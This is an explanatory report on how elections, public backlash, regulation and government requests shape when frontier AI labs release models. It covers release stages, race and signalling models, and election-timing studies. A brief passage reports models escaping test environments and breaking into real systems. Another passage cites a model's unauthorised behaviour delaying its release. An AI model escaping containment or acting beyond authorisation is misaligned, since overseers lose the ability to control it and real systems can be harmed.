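# How elections, public backlash and government pressure affect when AI labs release frontier models

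## How a model is released, and what could move the date

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability then available. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each lab decides when to release a new model, who gets it first, and in what stages everyone else gets access. In 2026 these decisions became a political issue in the United States. The government asked OpenAI to hold back a model, anger at AI was present throughout the midterms (the congressional elections halfway through a presidential term, on 3 November), and both OpenAI and Anthropic announced delays. Politics may have moved those dates, but the delays may also have had more routine causes, such as unfinished safety work or too few computer chips. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what a release consists of.

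### From finished training to general availability

The lab runs its own safety tests after training, and some during it. These check whether the model can help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon, and whether it ever acts against its instructions. Internal deployment usually comes next, when the lab's own staff and systems start using the model. Then outside testers get access, including government institutes and independent evaluators such as METR. Finally, the lab announces the model publicly, usually with a system card, the document in which it reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

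When a lab announces a model, it may open it to everyone or only to a chosen group, which is called a limited preview. The model reaches general availability when any ordinary customer can use it. In a staged release, the lab opens access in steps, starting with smaller versions or fewer users, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Labs sometimes withdraw a model or feature, temporarily or permanently. They cannot withdraw a model once they have released it with open weights, which means anyone can download its parameters.

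Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, went through most of these steps in 2026 and stopped before the last. The model's system card describes the process. Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review for the first time before letting staff use an early version widely, and staff got the model on 24 February. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested it. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, and Anthropic decided to give it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak revealed the model in March, Anthropic announced it in April, and a public version, Fable 5, came out in June.

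*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) puts the normal period of internal use before release at weeks or months, and Mythos Preview's at six weeks or more. Outsiders rarely see this stage. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on what they disclose, counted only seven that publish their release stages. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) attributes this silence partly to concerns that details could help competitors and that admitting models work with little human oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. Political pressure can therefore affect what a lab discloses as well as when it launches.

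Outside testing is often short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the public figures, which an AI model researched and a human spot-checked. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days and to GPT-5 from four weeks before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. If these figures are typical, outside testing can explain a wait of some weeks, but a wait of several months needs another explanation, though not necessarily a political one.

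The word "release" has several meanings. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. *Beyond Release* (2025) added that access also depends on whether people have the resources and skill to use what a lab has made available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "model release" to mean giving others the underlying model and "deployment" to mean putting a finished system to use. Journalists and labs use "release" for nearly all of these.

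### One model, five dates

A hypothetical lab finishes training a model on 2 March. In mid-May, while the model is in limited preview, a government asks the lab to wait three more weeks before releasing it to everyone.

| Step | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | 16 March | 16 March |
| Outside testers get access | 13 April | 13 April |
| Public announcement | 4 May | 4 May |
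| Limited preview for fifty companies | 11 May | 11 May |
| General availability | 1 June | 22 June |

The model took two, six, nine, ten or sixteen weeks to go from training to release, depending on which date is counted as the release. The government's request moved only the last of these dates and did not affect access for staff or the fifty companies.

If the lab had foreseen the objection in April and quietly moved its announcement, preview and general launch back by three weeks, ordinary customers would have waited just as long, but no outsider would have known about the delay. Research on political delays has to rely mostly on delays that outsiders can see, so it probably misses some.

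On 26 June 2026, OpenAI opened its new models to a small group of partners. It said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that the US government had requested the limited release, and promised general availability "in the coming weeks". Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the public launch would come on 9 July. If OpenAI would otherwise have released the models to everyone on 26 June, the request delayed public access by thirteen days.

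News reports regularly mix these dates up. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and listed what Anthropic had done towards it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a six-week delay to the public release. The headline *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) referred to a delay in training instead, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general release.

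The essay contains all of these. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay as saying that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Johnson's quotation from the essay shows that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests) were better, and had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model. Only the general-release pause directly concerned a date customers were waiting for.

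### Four political pressures

Elections are the simplest influence on a release date because they are scheduled publicly years ahead. A lab that fears its model will be used to fake videos during a campaign, or that candidates will seize on a scandal, can plan to launch after the vote. Some people suspect that OpenAI did this with Sora, the video generator it showed in February 2024 and released the month after that year's US presidential election.

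Backlash is organised or widespread public anger at a model, a lab or AI in general, and it follows no schedule. It affects releases through reputational risk, the harm a lab expects to its standing with users, the press, investors or officials if a release goes badly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

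A law in force may add a step to the release process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) noted that some European rules make companies explain in a report why they went ahead with a deployment. Even before a law passes, the prospect of it gives a lab reasons to look careful, either to soften the rules or to shape them. Johnson reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, had promised in September to make AI regulation a top priority. Amodei's essay, weeks after the midterms, paired Anthropic's delays with a proposal for legislation. The delays therefore help advertise the proposal, though they could also be sincere.

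Officials can also order or ask a particular lab to do something specific. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* linked the OpenAI request to a presidential order of early June 2026, which asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government review 30 days before release. The order makes this voluntary, but it may be less so in practice, since a company that refuses still has to deal with the same government afterwards.

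### Four rival explanations

When labs explain a delay, they mostly cite unfinished safeguards. When Fable 5 came out, Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

Sceptics often suspect that a lab is holding back a model because it lacks computing capacity, since a large model needs many chips to serve millions of people. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, described this suspicion about Mythos. Anthropic rejected it, saying that safety was its only motive.

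Competition mostly leads labs to release models sooner. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But competition can also lead a lab to keep a model internal. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether labs would publicly release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep these models internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. One interviewee thought labs would hold back their largest models because serving them is uneconomical and because competitors could copy them by distillation (training a cheaper model on their outputs).

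Poor product quality is probably the cause of delay that outsiders overlook most. A lab may hold back a model because it is slow, unreliable or annoying to use, but labs have little reason to say so publicly.

Some gaps between a model's announcement and its wider release are just a lab's usual practice. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*, only business customers of its cybersecurity platform had the model at first, and paying users complained. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the Business and Pro plans got it a day later, with the cheaper Plus plan to follow, and that earlier launches had gone in the same order. Because this happened two months before an election, someone who knew only the election date might have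 thought the election caused the delay.

### The date nobody observes

A delay is political only if the lab released the model later than the counterfactual date, when it would have released the model without the pressure in question. Nobody observes that date, and often the lab does not know it either, because internal launch plans frequently slip.

A launch has to wait for whichever obstacle clears last. Suppose a lab's safeguards will be ready on 20 October, but its executives have privately decided not to launch before an election on 3 November. Their decision then delays the launch by two weeks. If the safeguards slip to 10 November, the same decision causes no delay. A memo proving that a lab wanted to avoid an election would therefore not prove that the election delayed the launch. Nor does a true statement that the safeguards were late show that the lab would have launched had they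 been on time.

GPT-5.6 is a very clear case of political delay because OpenAI itself cited the government's request. But in the same announcement, OpenAI also attributed the "phased release" to uncertainty about how people might use so capable a model, and it limited access to an especially fast version while it added capacity. It might have held some kind of preview anyway. Thirteen days is a reasonable estimate of the political delay, but it depends on what OpenAI would otherwise have done.

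In most cases it is harder to tell what moved the date. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quoted its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar": it had become more persistent at its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Anthropic's November announcement came within a month of the midterms and of the company's stock-market debut, amid criticism from safety researchers, and Nolan reported that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay. These facts are compatible with one another, but they don't show what either company's timing would have been without outside pressure.

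Safety and politics are also harder to separate than the two lists suggest. Deciding how good a safeguard has to be takes judgement, and executives who expect hearings or protests may set a higher standard. A lab could then honestly say that it delayed a model because the safeguards were not ready, even though political pressure had raised the standard.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations do at least lead one to expect different things. These are tendencies, and a single case will seldom fit one row perfectly.

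| Explanation | What the lab holds back | For how long | What rivals do | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election calendar | Tools that could disrupt a campaign, such as realistic video or cloned voices | Until just after the vote | Hold similar tools over the same weeks | Launch soon after the vote, with few changes |
| Public backlash | The product that made people angry | No fixed end | Grow cautious if they sell something similar | The product returns quietly, returns altered, or disappears |
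| Regulation | Models that the rule covers, where it applies | As long as the required step takes | Wait too, if the same rule binds them | Launch when the step is complete; the same wait for the next model |
| Order or request | The model that officials named | Until officials agree | Carry on, unless officials ask them too | Launch within days |
| Unfinished safeguards | The most capable models, in risky fields above all | Until tests go well | Carry on, unless they share the weakness | Launch with new safeguards, whatever the political weather |
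| Scarce capacity | The models that cost most to run | Until more chips arrive | Carry on, if they have chips | Access widens slowly, with usage limits |
| A rival's launch | Little; launches mostly come early | Days or weeks | Launch close together | Quick follow-up versions |
| Product quality | The faulty model or feature | Until engineers fix it | Carry on | A visibly better product |

The last column is usually the most informative. If the model still does not appear after the election passes or the officials agree, the political explanation becomes doubtful. The political explanation for GPT-5.6 passes this test. The column on rivals is easier to misread, because a shared technical scare would make several labs delay together, just as political pressure would. Johnson recalls that over the summer of 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had escaped their test environments,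 in some cases breaking into real systems.

Backlash and unfinished safeguards are the hardest pair to separate, because a lab that is under attack tends to respond by adding safeguards.

### What different kinds of evidence can reach

Theory can show when a lab would benefit from waiting, and so which motives are plausible, but not whether any lab acted on them. Researchers can use statistics to compare many companies' decisions with election dates, but there are few labs and few elections, and launches are so frequent that some always fall near a vote. Former staff and internal documents give the most direct evidence of motive, but they usually cover a single company, and the people who talk often have a grievance against it or a stake in it.

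Reports on particular products give dates and stated reasons. Comparing what a lab did before and after an outcry can show that something changed, but often not that the outcry caused the change. Official records are the strongest evidence, since an order or an acknowledged request proves that the pressure existed and often shows which release date it changed. They omit what officials said by phone and what labs did in anticipation of pressure. A dated sequence of events, such as the months around the 2026 midterms, can rule out some explanations, because an event can affect a release only if it happened earlier or could be foreseen. The sequence alone is rarely enough to choose between the explanations that remain.

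## Theory: when it pays a lab to wait

A lab with a finished model can release it now or later. Waiting costs the lab the margin it would have earned in the meantime (revenue minus the cost of running the model). In exchange the lab gets time to fix the model, or a calmer moment to launch it, and either can reduce the loss it should expect from a scandal. Waiting pays if

p₀ × L₀ − p₁ × L₁ > m × w

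Here p₀ is the chance of a scandal if the lab releases now, and L₀ is what that scandal would cost the lab. p₁ and L₁ are the same quantities if the lab waits w weeks, and m is the weekly margin.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week, and the lab is considering eight more weeks of safety work. Waiting would cost $800 million. A scandal, such as a serious crime committed with the model's help, would cost the lab $20 billion in lawsuits and lost customers and investment.

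Waiting eight weeks pays off only if it cuts the chance of a scandal by more than four percentage points. A cut from 10% to 4% would save $1.2 billion, so the lab should wait. A cut from 2% to 1% would save only $200 million, so the lab should release now. The decision depends on how much waiting reduces the risk, not on how high the risk is to begin with. A lab that sees a 10% chance of scandal but doesn't think eight weeks would change it gains nothing by waiting.

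A rival can make waiting more expensive. If there is an even chance that it launches a similar model during those eight weeks, and coming second would cost the lab $1 billion in customers who never come back, the expected cost of waiting rises by $500 million. The total is now $1.3 billion, so the lab should release. If the lab is confident that its rival will also wait, the extra cost disappears.

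In the final case, an election falls at the end of the eight weeks. A scandal would cost the lab $20 billion before the vote, because candidates would compete to promise harsh laws, and $10 billion afterwards. The expected loss is $2 billion if the lab releases now (10% of $20 billion) and $400 million if it releases after the vote (4% of $10 billion). Waiting therefore reduces the expected loss by $1.6 billion, which is more than the lab would lose to its rival by delaying.

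| Situation | Cost of waiting | Expected loss avoided | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work cuts the chance from 2% to 1% | $800 million | $200 million | Release |
| Safety work cuts it from 10% to 4% | $800 million | $1.2 billion | Wait |
| The same, with a rival | $1.3 billion | $1.2 billion | Release |
| The same, with a rival and an election | $1.3 billion | $1.6 billion | Wait |
| Election only: no rival, and the chance stays at 10% | $800 million | $1 billion | Wait |

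In the last row, the lab waits for purely political reasons and launches the same model eight weeks later. But this result assumes that any scandal would break before the vote. If half of the scandals would surface only afterwards, waiting saves only $500 million and the lab should release without waiting. A lab that expects the election to produce a more hostile Congress might even hurry to launch before it.

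The same formula covers the other political pressures. Backlash increases what a lab would lose in a scandal. A law can set a minimum number of weeks to wait, and if officials ask a lab to wait, releasing early also brings the consequences of refusing them. L includes only the lab's own losses, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to prevent them. Pressure can raise L by making the lab lose something when it causes harm that it would otherwise ignore.

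The formula is hard to use because labs have no test that can distinguish a 4% chance of a scandal from a 1% chance. Executives can probably find an estimate that supports them, whether they want to launch or wait.

### What a week of delay costs

The weekly margin may be especially high just after launch. Willison (2026) quoted an essay on this point on 26 June by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan. According to Ball, labs recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its broad release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay uses up part of that period.

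Ball objected to government limits on who could use new models, arguing in part that they would discourage investment. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI worldwide, Ball said, and nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve only a hundred government-approved companies.

On this account, how much a lab loses from a delay depends on whether its rivals are delayed too. Suppose a lab has 26 good weeks before a rival catches up. If the rival keeps to its schedule, an eight-week delay takes away nearly a third of them. If the rival is also delayed eight weeks, the good period starts later but lasts as long, and the lab loses far less. So Ball's argument is stronger against an order that stops a single lab than against a rule that binds all of them.

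Ball was not a neutral observer, because OpenAI had hired him as head of strategic futures. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported the hire the same month, and Ball announced it in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. His reasoning is still plausible, but labs don't publish weekly margins for single models, so outsiders can't check how much of the cost labs recover in those months.

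### Why rivalry leads to haste

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, was published long before labs had frontier products to sell. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

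A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

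s = μ/(e × n)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams have only half as much enmity, they choose complete safety.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know their own capabilities, and it is also 67% when they know each other's. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

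If s represents safety work before a launch, the model implies that labs wait least when there are many of them, their AI systems are about equally good, and losing customers does them the most harm. The incentive to launch early is probably weaker for ordinary launches than in the model, which has one race and one winner, because a lab that loses one launch can win the next a few months later.

People seem drawn to race even when they bear the risk themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it built up a risk borne only by the participant who chose it. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, because the opponent's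 behaviour, early momentum and the fear of falling behind also mattered.

Labs might still wait if they knew their rivals would. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from those remarks and model two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm advances until it decides to stop for good. While the risk is low relative to the profit from advancing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop only if its rival stops too.

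If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point, but if the news arrives slowly enough, both may race until disaster. Information helps here because learning that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop as well. It hurts in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where firms learn that a rival's model is nearly as good and so have more reason to rush. A lab may announce a delay to persuade others to wait, but this works only if they can verify the delay and trust the lab.

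In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Competing labs require too large a reduction in danger, because delay lowers their odds of winning the market and because each counts only its own share of the possible harm. In the paper's model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while a common rule would stretch this to 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and its restraint achieves fairly little.

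Gan took the 18 months from a scenario and set the strength of competition to match that assumed pace, so the model is not evidence that labs race this fast. The model does suggest which government measures would slow them. Six companies signed a White House accord on safety audits in September 2026, but the accord set no limit on speed, and in the model it does not weaken the incentive to race.

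*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common comparison of the AGI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

### *The Oracle's Gambit*: a head start for defenders

These race models are about how fast labs develop AI, and they barely address when to release a finished AI model to the public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) models that decision for AI that can find flaws in software. Defenders can use such AI to repair flaws and attackers can use it to exploit them, so a lab may want to give defenders access first.

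The game's three players are the lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by choosing how many weeks the defender will have the new model before the attacker gets it, from zero (an ordinary public release) to 48. The lab can instead impose an embargo, which keeps the model from both sides for all 48 weeks.

The defender and the attacker then play one round per week, each taking one action at a time on a small number of flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then install it gradually. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to identify the flaw it fixes. Each step except shipping can fail, and a better AI model makes success more likely.

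An attack on a completely unpatched flaw does one unit of damage to the defender per week, and the attacker gains the same amount. The damage shrinks as users install the patch. The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a fixed amount for every week it holds the model back from the public. This is the same waiting calculation as before, except that the benefit of waiting is preventing attacks instead of avoiding a scandal.

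Landolt and colleagues based the speed of patching on industry data, which put the average repair time at about 63 days. They had no data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and settled on 0.05 units a week. For the success rates they gave test results and system cards to five expert characters, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The characters estimated rates for five models:

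| Chance of success per week | Find a flaw | Write an exploit | Work back from a patch | Write a patch | Test a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 4% | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 12% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 12% | 15% | 22% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 14% | 17% | 24% | 29% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 31% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 37% |

Giving both sides a better model at the same time does little for the defender. Moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's welfare. The defender has more steps to complete. At the rates in the table, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about seven weeks on average to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender with the same model needs about ten to ship a patch. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs nearly twelve weeks, so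 a defender with Mythos Preview is slightly faster on average.

Giving defenders early access is better than an immediate public release when the damage it prevents outweighs the cost of delay. The best early-access period is shorter when delay is more expensive, and longer when the new model is a bigger improvement on the old one. An embargo makes the lab wait the full 48 weeks without giving anyone early access.

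To allow for errors in the estimated rates, Landolt and colleagues varied them at random 150 times for each step from one model to the next. Early access was the best choice in 80% of runs for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview. When there were two flaws, the best early-access window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. It cut the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and was worth 3.48 units to the defender, against a delay cost of 1.2.

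The 168 days shouldn't be taken as a forecast. With one flaw instead of two, the best window falls to 84 days, and real software has far more than two. The game also doesn't model safeguards like those on the public version that Anthropic released about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. The more robust result is that a lab can have a good reason to keep a model that is skilled at hacking in limited preview for months, even without political or public pressure, so a long preview of such a model is weak evidence of political pressure.

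### What the game leaves out

The game has only one lab, so it leaves out the race described earlier. It also assumes the lab cares about the defender's losses as much as the defender does. A real lab would probably care less and choose a shorter window, especially if a rival were about to launch.

Landolt and colleagues leave out politics and reputation. A lab that fears blame for attacks with its model would extend the window. Complaints from customers without access would shorten it, and a government could set a minimum length or object to the lab's choice of partners. Any of these could matter more than the assumed weekly cost of 0.05.

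Fear of public backlash could also keep a lab from ever releasing a model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks continuing to release more advanced models might become "super unpopular" and that labs might worry about a strong government reaction. Such a lab could still use its best model internally.

Amodei had proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 days before using a new model to train its successor. Patel suggested starting this waiting period only when the lab releases the model to the public. That would discourage labs from holding models back, because each week of delay would also delay the successor.

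### Costly signals

When a lab says it delayed a model for safety, outsiders have to decide whether to believe it. A costly signal is an act that shows intent because someone without that intent would lose too much by doing it. Most of the theory of these signals comes from the study of states. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes the basic problem that people cannot credibly reveal what they privately know if others know they have a reason to lie.

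Suppose outsiders cannot tell two labs apart. One takes harm to the public seriously and thinks eight weeks of safety work would prevent $1.2 billion in losses. The other counts only its own losses and puts the benefit at $200 million. If the delay costs $800 million, only the first lab will wait, unless the second expects the good publicity to be worth more than $600 million. When only the first lab would wait, a delay is strong evidence that a lab takes harm to the public seriously.

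But suppose both labs are so short of chips that they could hardly have sold the model anyway, and waiting costs just $150 million. Then both wait, and outsiders learn nothing about either lab. A cheap delay therefore proves little about a lab's motives, even when the lab describes them truthfully.

Signals can be costly in different ways. A government can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can also pay a cost up front, pay in instalments, or pay a cost that it may later recover. A delayed release is mostly a payment in instalments, since the lab gives up profit each week it waits, though it recovers some of the money if customers buy later. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI and counted Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot in 2022 as a signal of this kind. It also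 cautioned that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences.

Delays are also easy to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. Outsiders can't see when a lab would otherwise have released a model, so the lab can announce a six-week delay even if the model would not have been ready any sooner. A promise to launch no earlier than a stated date is harder to fake, but it doesn't reveal the original plan.

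Observers disagreed in 2026 about how much a lab loses by slowing down. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that calls to slow AI development might be sincere, but argued that a slower pace would also give labs the time they needed to deal with imbalances from rapid progress. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If they are right, a lab loses little by slowing down, so doing so is weak evidence of its intentions. Holding back a finished model is a much larger sacrifice, and much stronger evidence, if Ball is right about the months after launch. Each view could be true of different models, depending on how close the nearest rival is and whether the lab has chips to spare.

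Even an expensive delay does not show what the lab was afraid of. In the example, a lab that waits eight weeks gives up $800 million, whether it is repairing a dangerous model or keeping that model out of an election campaign. Outsiders can begin to tell which only by finding out what the lab did during the delay.

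## Statistics: election calendars, company decisions and AI release dates

A single delay rarely shows what a company was afraid of, but thousands of decisions by many companies may show a pattern. Economists have compared how companies build factories, sell shares, hire workers and publish bad news near elections and at other times. Elections suit this kind of study because companies can't affect when they are held.

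### Waiting to see who wins

Julio and Yook (2012), in *Political uncertainty and corporate investment cycles*, found that companies invest an average of 4.8% less in election years, after controlling for growth opportunities and economic conditions. The Cato Institute (2011) described their sample as publicly traded companies in 48 countries, with national elections from 1980 to 2005. Julio and Yook considered several explanations and found support for the idea that companies put off spending until they know who will govern.

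An invented example shows why waiting for the vote can be sensible. A company can build a factory for $100 million. The factory will be worth $130 million if one party wins and $80 million if the other does, with even odds. Building before the vote brings an expected profit of $5 million. If the company waits and builds only if the friendlier party wins, its expected profit is $15 million, because it has an even chance of making $30 million. It should therefore wait unless the delay costs more than $10 million. Waiting has this value only because the company can't get its money back after building.

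Studies of US governor elections find effects of a similar size. Jens, in *Political Uncertainty and Investment*, found that investment falls 5% before these elections, and by up to 15% among companies particularly exposed to politics. Close races should create the most uncertainty, but they also tend to coincide with economic downturns, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Jens used governors' term limits to address this, and found that estimates made without them understated the effect of close elections by more than half. Chen, Cihan and colleagues (2017), in *Political Uncertainty and Firm Investment*, found that companies based in states with an election made 9% fewer acquisitions in the second half of the election year.

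*Political regimes, investment and electoral uncertainty* found that investment in intangible assets falls by 4.47% in parliamentary election years. An AI model has more in common with an intangible asset, such as a patent, than with a factory.

### Stock market listings

A company's first sale of shares to the public (IPO) is probably the most like a model launch of these decisions, because it is a public event that attracts a lot of attention and happens on a single day the company chooses. Çolak, Durnev and Qian (2017), in *Political Uncertainty and IPO Activity*, studied 5,727 IPOs between 1988 and 2011, a period with 317 governors' elections. They treated the 12 months before each vote as the election year.

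The researchers added up each state's listings for each year of the four-year election cycle. The average state had 29 listings in the year before the election year, 25 in the election year, and 31 and 36 in the next two years. After allowing for economic conditions and the stock market, they found that listings fell in election years by 15% or 18% of the average number, depending on the statistical method. The rebound suggests that many companies postponed their listings rather than abandoning them.

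Something other than the elections might have reduced listings in those years, so Çolak and colleagues also compared states that had an election with neighbours that did not. Indiana, for example, elects its governor in a different year from all four of its neighbours, so a regional slump would affect all five states while the election affects only Indiana. Across 569 such pairs, the state with the election had 1.83 fewer listings than its neighbour. When the researchers assigned neighbours or election years at random, they found no significant difference.

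The details are also consistent with companies waiting out uncertainty. Listings fell further when the election result was harder to predict, and among companies that did most of their business in the state or relied on government contracts. Companies that listed in election years also got lower prices for their shares, relative to estimates of their value. Only 23 of the 50 states averaged fewer listings in election years than in other years, but those 23 included the ten busiest, which produced 77% of all listings.

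Çolak and colleagues chose governors' elections partly because the period they studied contained only six presidential elections, which they considered too few for statistical conclusions. The United States has had one presidential election and one set of midterms since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

### Favours to politicians

Companies may also time their decisions to help politicians they know. Bertrand, Kramarz and colleagues (2018), in *The Cost of Political Connections*, looked for this in France, where many chief executives used to work in government. Former civil servants made up 11% of chief executives in the study's 1987–2002 sample but controlled more than 60% of publicly traded assets (Schoar, 2018).

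In election years, companies with politically connected chief executives created more jobs, opened more plants and closed fewer than other companies did, especially in cities with close races. These favours seem to have cost the companies money, as their return on assets was 1–2% lower than that of unconnected companies, according to the study, published in the Review of Finance. The connected companies got no larger subsidies or tax breaks in return, and Schoar suspected that the chief executives were using company resources to improve their standing among the political elite. They also helped politicians on the opposite political side, so ideology probably wasn't the main motive.

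French banks seem to have benefited from lending more around elections. In *Private Credit under Political Influence*, Delatte, Matray and Pinardon-Touati studied lending from 2007 to 2017 and found that credit to companies rose 9–14% in areas where a powerful incumbent faced a contested election. The banks that lent more went on to win a larger share of the profitable business of lending to local public bodies.

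A lab that holds back a risky model until after a vote would be acting more like Chinese companies that delay bad news until after political events. *Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Information* (Piotroski, Wong and Zhang, 2015) studied listed Chinese companies from 1993 to 2011, around meetings of the Communist Party's National Congress and promotions of senior provincial politicians. Hidden news can't be observed directly, so the researchers looked for its effects on share prices. If companies delay bad news, their shares should crash less often before the political event and more often after it.

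Piotroski and colleagues found this pattern, which was strongest in the three months before the event and among companies with closer political connections. Newspapers also published fewer articles about the affected companies before the event. Share prices are indirect evidence, but the drop in coverage makes it more likely that information was being held back.

Investors who profit from bad news can make it harder to hide. In 2010, China's regulator began to allow short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for selected companies. *Short Sellers and Politically Motivated Bad News Hoarding* (Deng, Jiang and Young, Duke University, 2020) used data from 2002 to 2018 and found that companies suppressed less bad news around political meetings and other national events once investors could sell their shares short.

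### From factories to AI models

Political uncertainty gives a lab more reason to delay spending than to delay a launch. A lab can't recover the cost of a data centre if a hostile government is elected, but it can launch a model shortly before the election, earn money from it, and restrict or withdraw it later if the rules change. Open-weight models are the exception, because a lab can't withdraw them once they are released. If labs behaved like the companies in these studies, elections would delay open-weight releases more than releases of models that run only on the lab's own servers.

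An election also resolves less uncertainty for an AI lab than for a company that depends on state contracts. The day after a midterm vote, the lab knows who will sit in Congress but not what laws they will pass, and it could take years to find out. Lower share prices around elections discourage companies from listing, but AI releases face no obvious equivalent, since customers don't pay less for a chatbot during a campaign.

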